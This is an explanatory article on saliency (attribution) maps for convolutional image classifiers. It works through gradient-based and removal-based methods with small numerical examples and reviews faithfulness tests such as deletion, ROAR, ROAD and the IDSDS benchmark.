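# Saliency Explanations of Convolutional Networks and Their Relation to Task Performance

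## What saliency maps show and what can be asked of them

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array the size of an input image that scores each pixel's importance to one output of a neural network. Researchers usually draw it over the image as a heatmap, with the strongest color on the pixels that mattered most. The procedure that computes the map from a network and an image is a saliency method. Most saliency methods date from the years after 2012, when convolutional neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins. (Vision scientists use the same name for a map of where people's eyes go first, which is a separate subject.)

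A convolutional network classifies an image through a long chain of arithmetic that starts from single pixels, which mean very little to a person. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a chapter of teaching notes, traces the need for after-the-fact analysis, such as saliency maps, to these two features. With a trustworthy map, a doctor could check whether a network that grades eye disease relied on the lesions, and a developer could find out that a cow detector relies on grass. How far to trust a map depends a good deal on how its method works, and the methods differ more than their similar-looking heatmaps suggest.

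### A classifier small enough to follow

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design: several rounds of convolution, rectification and (optionally) max pooling, then a few fully connected layers and a softmax. One round is enough to see how it works. Take a 3 × 3 grayscale image in which 0 is black and 1 is white:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

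A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The filter $\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$ responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. It fits into this image in four positions and produces the feature map $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces each negative value with zero, which leaves $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. Here a single window covers the whole feature map, so the output is 2.

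The last layer turns that number into one logit per class, a logit being the network's raw score before any conversion to probabilities. Suppose the class "edge" has weight 1 and no constant term, and the class "no edge" has weight −1 and a constant of 2. The logits are then 2 and 0. The softmax function converts them into probabilities,

$$p_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}},$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The result is 0.88 for "edge" and 0.12 for "no edge".

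A working network differs mainly in size. Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network, with 96 filters in the first layer, on 1.3 million labeled images to sort images into 1,000 classes. At each step, the training program runs a batch of images through the network and measures the error with a loss function. It then works backward from the output to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. This is called backpropagation. Finally, the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

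Many networks also use dropout during training, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off at test time. Zeiler and Fergus dropped half the units in two fully connected layers. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) dropped 20 percent of the inputs and 50 percent of the units after each pooling layer. In the toy network, a training step that dropped the pooled unit would swap the two logits and reverse the answer.

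### Maps from gradients

Backpropagation can just as well hold the weights fixed and compute the derivative of a logit with respect to the pixels. That derivative is the oldest and simplest saliency map for these networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, $S_c(x)=w_c^\top x+b_c$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For a color image they take the largest magnitude across the color channels:

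$$M_{ij}=\max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|_{x_0}$$

They use the logit instead of the softmax probability because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They give this reason for a related technique in the same paper.

In the toy network, the plain gradient map is 1 on the four pixels of the top-left window and 0 on the other five, because max pooling passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest value. Input times gradient, a variant that multiplies each derivative by its pixel's value, is nonzero only on the two white pixels in that window, because the other two are black.

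A linear network shows the difference more starkly. Let a 2 × 2 image have the logit $S=5x_1+x_2-4x_3+0x_4$.

| Pixel | Value | Weight | Gradient (magnitude) | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, $x_1$ | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Top right, $x_2$ | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bottom left, $x_3$ | 0 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bottom right, $x_4$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient map is brightest at the top left and next brightest at the bottom left. The product map is brightest at the top right and blank at the bottom left. The network is fully known and both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with an investment example. Capital in ten years is $1.05x_1+10x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and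 1,000 in the second. The gradient is the return on the next dollar, which is about ten times higher for the second investment. The product is the amount each investment contributes to the final capital, which is 105,000 dollars for the first and 10,000 for the second. The paper calls these local and global attribution, and in general they don't agree on the size or rank of the inputs' attributions.

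Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if the gradients are multiplied by the input and black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognizes the ball correctly. The multiplication can also add sharp edges from the photograph that are absent from the gradients.

The plain gradient has its own blind spot, which is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-unit example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterward. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is input times gradient, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the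 actual image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and the user can check whether the steps were fine enough by seeing how closely the scores add up to that difference.

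Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients on the 2 × 2 network reproduces the product column of the table. With a white baseline the four scores become −4.5, −0.1, 4 and 0, so the black pixel, which scored zero before, now has the highest score in the map. Even with a fixed baseline, the division depends on the method. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a method from economics, also satisfies completeness but gives each input half, and they concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations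 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four repaired versions. The repaired theorems hold within a stated class of methods, and they give a user who doesn't want those particular axioms no reason to choose Integrated Gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides up the output, but it works backward one layer at a time. It assigns the whole logit to the output unit as "relevance". Each unit $j$ then shares its relevance $r_j$ among the units $i$ below it, in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

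$$r_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}x_i}{\sum_{i'}w_{ji'}x_{i'}+b_j+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\cdot)}\;r_j$$

The small $\epsilon$, which takes the sign of the rest of the denominator, prevents division by zero. In the toy network, the logit of 2 passes down to the winning window and splits equally between its two white pixels, giving each a score of 1. Input times gradient gave the same scores because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, it equals the $\epsilon$ version of LRP in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Although the two methods were motivated differently, their agreement in such networks is therefore not independent evidence. With other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, the methods differ, and Ancona and colleagues found that $\epsilon$-LRP then fails to produce meaningful maps. The equivalence need not hold for other LRP rules.

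Gradient maps of large networks tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative jumps about over distances too small for a person to notice, and showed one case where it did. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M_c(x+g_k),\qquad g_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

*SmoothGrad* recommends noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 samples. Training the network on noisy images cleaned up the maps further, an early sign that training choices affect saliency maps. The paper judged the maps by eye, and allowed that the speckle smoothing removes might accurately reflect what the network does. Smoothing also adds some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples that fall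 outside the valid range of pixel values, and puts the proportion of this added noise as high as 12.6 percent.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues, produces cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass. Suppose three ReLUs had inputs of 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass and receive gradients of 0.4, 1.1 and −0.5 in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the input was negative, so it passes on 0.4, 0 and −0.5. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative gradient, so it passes on 0.4, 0 and 0. This removes the influence of units that reduce the output under study. The pictures are sharp, but, as Springenberg and colleagues note, they are no longer derivatives of anything the network computes. One symptom appears in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), where the guided maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical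 for a photograph of both animals.

Grad-CAM, their alternative, stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, where each feature map still has a spatial layout. It averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of feature map $A^k$ to get one weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps, and discards negative values:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

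The Grad-CAM map is coarse, 14 × 14 for the VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. To restore fine detail, they also multiply it by the guided backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM. The averaging step is questionable. In the toy network, the rectified feature map is $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ and the gradient is 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The gradient averages to a weight of ¼, so the Grad-CAM map is $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}$. The bottom-left position gets half the score of the top-left, even though pooling discarded its value and a small change to it would not affect the output. Bau remarks that the averaging rule has no simple theoretical justification beyond working well in practice.

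### Maps from removal

The remaining methods treat the network as a sealed box. They change the image and record what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus moved a gray square across each picture and plotted the probability of the correct class at every position. With one photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face made the probability drop sharply, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", there being a ball in the picture. For single pixels the occlusion score is

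$$R_i=S_c(x)-S_c(x_{[x_i=0]}),$$

the fall in the logit when pixel $i$ goes to zero.

An occlusion score is easier to interpret than most gradient scores, but the choice of square is arbitrary. Ancona and colleagues found that the size of the square changes the map, and that in their example only the larger squares focused the map on the main subject. Occlusion is also slow, because the network must run hundreds of times for one image.

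Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once and at random. A RISE score is the expected output $f$ over random masks $m$ that leave the pixel visible, which the program estimates from $N$ samples:

$$R_i=\mathbb E\big[f(x\odot m)\mid m_i=1\big]\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[m_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f\big(x\odot m^{(n)}\big)\,m_i^{(n)}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. To make a mask, the program randomly fills a small grid with ones and zeros, enlarges it smoothly until it is slightly larger than the image, and crops it at a random offset. Masking every pixel independently would require far more samples and could produce patterns that themselves disturb the network. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes the score in the simplified case as the mean prediction when the pixel is present. An irrelevant pixel therefore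 does not score zero. In the 2 × 2 network, if each pixel survives half the time, the four RISE scores are 0.95, 1.15, 0.70 and 0.70. The last two pixels contribute nothing to the prediction for this image and score the average prediction, so only differences within a RISE map are informative.

All these methods give each pixel a single score, which cannot show that one pixel matters if another is removed. In the toy network, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients from black, $\epsilon$-LRP and single-pixel occlusion all assign 1 to each of the two white pixels in the winning window and 0 to everything else. Blacking out both pixels should then lower the logit by 2. It falls by only 1, because the third white pixel, which scored 0 in every map, now forms an edge in the neighboring window. The four methods agree exactly, but they all miss this effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that,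 for the methods they compared, the scores add up to the effect of removing a group of pixels, for groups of every size, only when the network behaves linearly.

### Four things people mean by a good map

Papers often call one saliency map better than another without saying in what respect. "Better" can refer to at least four properties, and a map can have some without the others.

Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how well a map reflects what the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to accurately explain the function the network has learned. They think it usually conflicts with legibility, since only a description of the entire network would be fully faithful. To measure faithfulness, they compared each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.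 Grad-CAM's correlation is higher but still weak, and occlusion is itself a saliency method that uses an arbitrary patch.

Plausibility is how well the map agrees with what people consider the relevant part of the image. A common measure is the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that no such measure can establish that a map is correct. If a classifier labels a picture "car" because of the road, a map that highlights the road is correct but counts as a miss in the pointing game. Ancona and colleagues warn that informal inspection has the same bias, because people favor maps that match their expectations over maps that may reflect the network more closely. The argument seems hard to refute, but plausibility still has a modest use. If a network is known on other grounds to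 rely on the object, a map that misses the object is suspect.

Stability is how little the map changes when the image changes in ways that should not matter. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, who altered images slightly and found that the highlighted pixels moved even though the prediction stayed the same. That is worrying for anyone who wants to act on a map. But a method that always highlighted the center of the picture would be perfectly stable, and fairly plausible because people often center their subjects in photographs, without depending on the network at all. And if a network's gradient fluctuates between an image and a near copy, a faithful map of that gradient has to fluctuate too.

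A map is useful if it helps a person do something. Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects each one depicted. The workers were right 61 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 percent with guided backpropagation. To show how maps can help developers, the same researchers trained a network on image-search pictures to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but reached only 82 percent accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, the retrained network reached 90 percent. Someone grading those maps for plausibility might have marked them down for missing the stethoscope, but the maps were useful because they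 exposed a bad reason for the network's predictions, which they could do only by being at least roughly faithful.

### Where performance comes in

Engineers watch a network's task performance most closely, and none of these four quantities measures it. For a classifier, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. The loss is a finer-grained measure. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the true class $y$. If the toy image does contain an edge, its loss is $-\ln 0.88\approx0.13$. Had the network given "edge" only 0.51, the answer would still be correct but the loss would be 0.67, so two networks can have the same accuracy and different losses. An agent that plays a video game has no correct labels to match. After each action the game returns a reward, a number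 such as the points scored, and the agent's performance is its total reward per game, averaged over many games. A saliency map for such an agent explains the score of one action, just as a classifier's map explains a logit.

Accuracy, loss and reward measure how well a network performs on a test set or in a game, whereas faithfulness depends on both the network and the saliency method. The 2 × 2 network's accuracy stays the same while its map changes from one column of the table to the next. A map can also be faithful to a network that performs badly. A network with random weights classifies at chance, but its gradient is as well defined as that of an accurate network, and its Integrated Gradients scores still sum to the difference between its outputs for the input and the baseline.

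Could a network's performance stand in for the faithfulness of its saliency maps? Accuracy can be measured in minutes against known labels, but faithfulness has no known answers to check against. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. High accuracy might seem to rule out the network. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues also hints at a link. They showed 54 workers pairs of maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. Judging from Guided Grad-CAM maps alone, the workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they could judge only how sensible the maps looked, which is plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the experiment compared only two networks.

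## Tests that remove parts of the image

Accuracy is a doubtful proxy for faithfulness, so researchers have looked for ways to test maps directly, and most have settled on some form of deletion test. If a map correctly identifies the pixels that mattered to the network, removing its highest-scoring pixels should lower the network's output faster than removing others. The test needs no labels and no assumptions about where the network should look. However, removing pixels leaves holes that make the image unusual, and this may itself change the output. Most refinements since 2015 try to separate this effect from the effect of losing the information in those pixels.

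### Flipping, deleting and inserting

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early version of this test on handwritten digits. Black pixels had a value of 1 and white pixels −1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. The output for the correct digit fell quickly when they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. They also flipped only high-scoring pixels of blank background, which turned 3s into 8s. The gap on the left of a 3 is evidence against an 8, so a faithful map can highlight blank background.

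Pixels in photographs have no natural opposite. A gray box hides a flower well enough, as Bach and colleagues remarked, but it doesn't hide a gray road or a koala's fur. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, therefore filled regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the region the map scored highest. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ is the output for the predicted class, their measure is the area over the perturbation curve:

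$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over images, and a larger area means a better map. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions, or 15.7 percent of each picture, in 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets. LRP scored best on all three. On one dataset, plain gradient maps did worse than a random ordering of the regions. The network had been trained on a different collection of pictures, and Samek and colleagues suspected that its gradients meant little on this dataset.

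The most familiar tests of this kind today are the deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed alongside RISE. For the deletion score, a program sets the highest-scoring pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, until the image is blank. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. The insertion score starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in order of importance, so higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred copy for insertion instead of a blank canvas because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain background for a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can usually recover a small blurred region from its surroundings.

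In *Making Sense of Dependence*, a 2022 paper on a black-box saliency method, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. This may be why the smooth maps of RISE do so well on insertion. The paper favors deletion because deletion starts at the real image and stays near it for a while, whereas insertion starts far from any real image.

### The out-of-domain problem

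When removing pixels lowers a network's output, the reason may be only that the altered image differs from the training images, even if the network did not use the removed pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with a constant cut accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on images with 90 percent of the pixels missing reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and most of the original drop occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network.

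A poor map can do well on a deletion test if removing the pixels it ranks highest makes an especially disruptive pattern. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) observes that finely scattered holes tend to destroy a network's performance wherever they fall. In a follow-up, *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2021) counted how many pixels had to be removed before VGG-16 changed its answer. Random removal took about 20 percent of the image, plain gradients and Grad-CAM both took roughly 12 to 14 percent, and their own method, DeepMaps, took about 10 percent.

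They then repeated the test on each image using maps the same method had made for other images. These borrowed maps have the right texture in the wrong places, so they control for damage caused by texture alone. Plain gradient maps needed about 10 percentage points fewer pixels than their borrowed counterparts, and DeepMaps needed almost 20 fewer. With this control, Grad-CAM did better than plain gradients, although it had looked no better before.

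Deletion and insertion are still widely used without such a control. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports both, but cautions that they construct inputs the model has never seen. It omits two related scores, average drop and average increase, because other researchers had found a flaw in them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong map named Fake-CAM that can beat leading methods on existing metrics. In an example from *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024), an adversarial map named SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion for a picture of a rooster, with a deletion area 76.66 percent smaller. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) describes maps built to maximize modified versions of the two scores, and a high score is weak evidence for a map that was optimized for it.

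### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with unfamiliar images by making them familiar. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average color.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training images, five for each setting.
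4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the map.

They applied this to 18 methods on three datasets, which required 540 altered datasets, and compared the results with random removal and with a simple edge detector that ignores the network. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level of removal, though they had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad didn't help, and often made the underlying method worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

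Besides the computing time it takes, ROAR has the drawback that the networks it tests are not the network that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues' check on artificial data shows why this matters. They fitted a linear classifier to 16 inputs, four of which carried information about the label, and used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative inputs.

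They took this as a success for ROAR, but the formula for their data allows another reading. All 16 inputs share a noise term, so a linear model can use the 12 "uninformative" inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. If the model did so, it relied on those 12 inputs, and part of the fast decline reflected that reliance. ROAR measures whether the information in the removed pixels is available elsewhere, which depends partly on the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns what matters to a model's accuracy, whereas a saliency map is supposed to explain what matters to a particular prediction.

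### The shape of the hole

Retraining can also give a faithful map a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A faithful map highlights the object, so ROAR cuts a hole there. The retrained network can then infer the side from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high, which lowers the map's score.

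They express the leak in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixels, which the test ought to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last term can cancel the second, but only if the altered image hides where pixels were removed, and filling the holes with a constant color hides almost none of this. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full images.

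This leakage makes Hooker and colleagues' "worse than random" finding harder to interpret. A reasonable map could easily do worse than random removal, because holes that trace an object may reveal a lot about the class, while random holes reveal nothing about it. But leakage probably isn't the whole explanation, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove entire objects and still beat random removal by a wide margin.

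Rong and colleagues made the fill less conspicuous by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbors each had a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. With a constant fill, the rankings of eight methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first were unrelated to the rankings when the least relevant were removed first (rank correlation −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining no longer changed the rankings much, so they dropped it and named the resulting test remove and debias (ROAD). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

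The new fill also changed the results for individual methods. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad moved from last to first among four variants, so at least on CIFAR-10 the evidence against SmoothGrad depended on the fill color. Smoothness can also affect a ROAR result. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps raised its result to about the level of Grad-CAM's, although smoothing adds no information about the network.

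### Why a deletion curve cannot compare two networks

These comparisons are between methods on one network. Finding out whether better networks have better maps requires comparing scores across networks, and deletion curves are poorly suited to that. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that their scores were better for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, which made sense to them because ResNet-50 is the better classifier. In their table, this is true for insertion, where RISE scored 0.727 on ResNet-50 and 0.666 on VGG-16. The opposite is true for deletion, where lower is better and RISE scored 0.108 on ResNet-50 and 0.098 on VGG-16. The other three methods they tested followed the same pattern. A network that gives lower probabilities throughout would produce this result, because the areas under both curves would shrink.

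A network's calibration is how closely its probabilities match its actual success rate, and it can change while every answer stays the same. Suppose a network with two classes has logits that differ by 6 on the full image, and by 3, 1 and 0 after a program deletes one third, two thirds and all of the image. A second network is identical except that all its logits are half as large.

| Image removed | Logit difference | Probability | Halved difference | Probability |
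|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 | 3 | 0.953 |
| One third | 3 | 0.953 | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| All | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The two networks have the same accuracy, and their gradient maps rank the pixels in the same order. But the areas under their probability curves are 0.81 for the first and 0.72 for the second, so the second network appears to have the better map.

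*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns against comparing such curves directly when the networks differ in calibration, and uses a normalized area instead. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which applies deletion and insertion to a model that answers questions about images, rescales the output using the blank and original images as reference points. Such rescaling aligns the ends of the curves, but the middles can still differ. If both probability curves in the example are rescaled to run from 1 to 0, their areas are 0.62 and 0.49, a larger gap than before rescaling.

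### Deleting one patch at a time

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) introduces the in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS), a test designed to avoid unfamiliar images, leaking masks and the effect of calibration all at once.

The procedure starts by fine-tuning the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training set). In half of the training images, chosen at random, the program blanks one random patch out of 16. At test time it runs each image whole and then 16 more times, each time with a different patch blanked, and records how far the logit of the target class falls. It also adds up the saliency scores inside each patch. The result is the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in the logit, averaged over $N$ images:

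$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}r\Big(\big\langle A(f_{t_n},x_n)_{p_m}\big\rangle,\ \big\langle f_{t_n}(x_n)-f_{t_n}(x_n^{p_m})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here $A(f_{t_n},x_n)_{p_m}$ is the sum of the map's scores in patch $p_m$, $f_{t_n}$ is the logit of the target class, $x_n^{p_m}$ is the image without that patch, and $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation across the patches. The value of $r$ ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), with 0 for unrelated rankings.

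An example with four patches shows the calculation:

| Patch | Map score | Rank | Logit drop | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

When there are no ties, $r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{P(P^2-1)}$, where $d$ is the difference between a patch's two ranks and $P$ is the number of patches. Here $P=4$ and $\sum d^2=2$, so $r=1-\frac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.8$. Halving all the logits halves all the drops but doesn't change their ranks, so the score is still 0.8.

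Fine-tuning trains the network on the kind of image used in the test. The blanked patch is chosen at random, so its position gives no information about the class. The same fine-tuned network can be used to test every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each. One weakness of using ranks is that if a network's logit hardly changes whichever patch is missing, tiny differences decide the order, and a reasonable map may score badly.

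The score applies to the fine-tuned network, not the original, but the two seem to be close. Fine-tuning changed ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.12 to 76.92 percent. On images missing their most damaging patch, accuracy rose from 41.94 to 53.97 percent, which suggests that the network had adapted to missing patches. The probability the fine-tuned network gave the target class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

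Hesse and colleagues also checked whether their arbitrary choices affected the ranking of methods. Rankings with 4 and 16 patches had a rank correlation of 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches 0.90. Replacing the blank fill with random values gave a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking, and blur gave 0.96. Across five random seeds for the fine-tuning, every correlation was at least 0.996. These figures are reassuring, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, so they hardly predicted the effect of a patch that small.

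### How the methods ranked

The benchmark covers 23 methods. Nineteen ran on an ordinary ResNet-50, two belong to networks designed to be explainable, and two work only on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives a selection of the methods and includes two older tests for comparison, single deletion without fine-tuning and incremental deletion, which removes patches cumulatively. Higher is better in every column.

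| Method | IDSDS | Without fine-tuning | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (explainable network) | 0.797 | – | – |
| B-cos ResNet-50 (explainable network) | 0.314 | – | – |
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
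| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |
| Input × gradient | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.224 |
| Input × gradient, SmoothGrad | −0.005 | −0.006 | 0.188 |

The best general-purpose method, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of random pixel values, reaches only 0.255. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM instead comes first by a clear margin.

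BagNet-33's 0.797 is much higher than the rest, and its design explains much of the gap. The network scores small, 33-pixel-wide windows of the image and averages the results, so the effect of one patch depends little on the others. Deleting single patches therefore reveals most of what determines the network's output. BagNet-33 is also less accurate than ResNet-50.

SmoothGrad lowered the IDSDS of every method that Hesse and colleagues combined it with. Integrated Gradients fell from 0.196 to 0.049, and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 0.213 to 0.102. Hooker and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with ROAR, and the agreement lends it some support because the two tests have different faults. The results differ for SmoothGrad-Squared, which did very well in ROAR but lowered the IDSDS of Integrated Gradients to 0.075. Both kinds of smoothing improve the score of Integrated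 Gradients in the incremental column.

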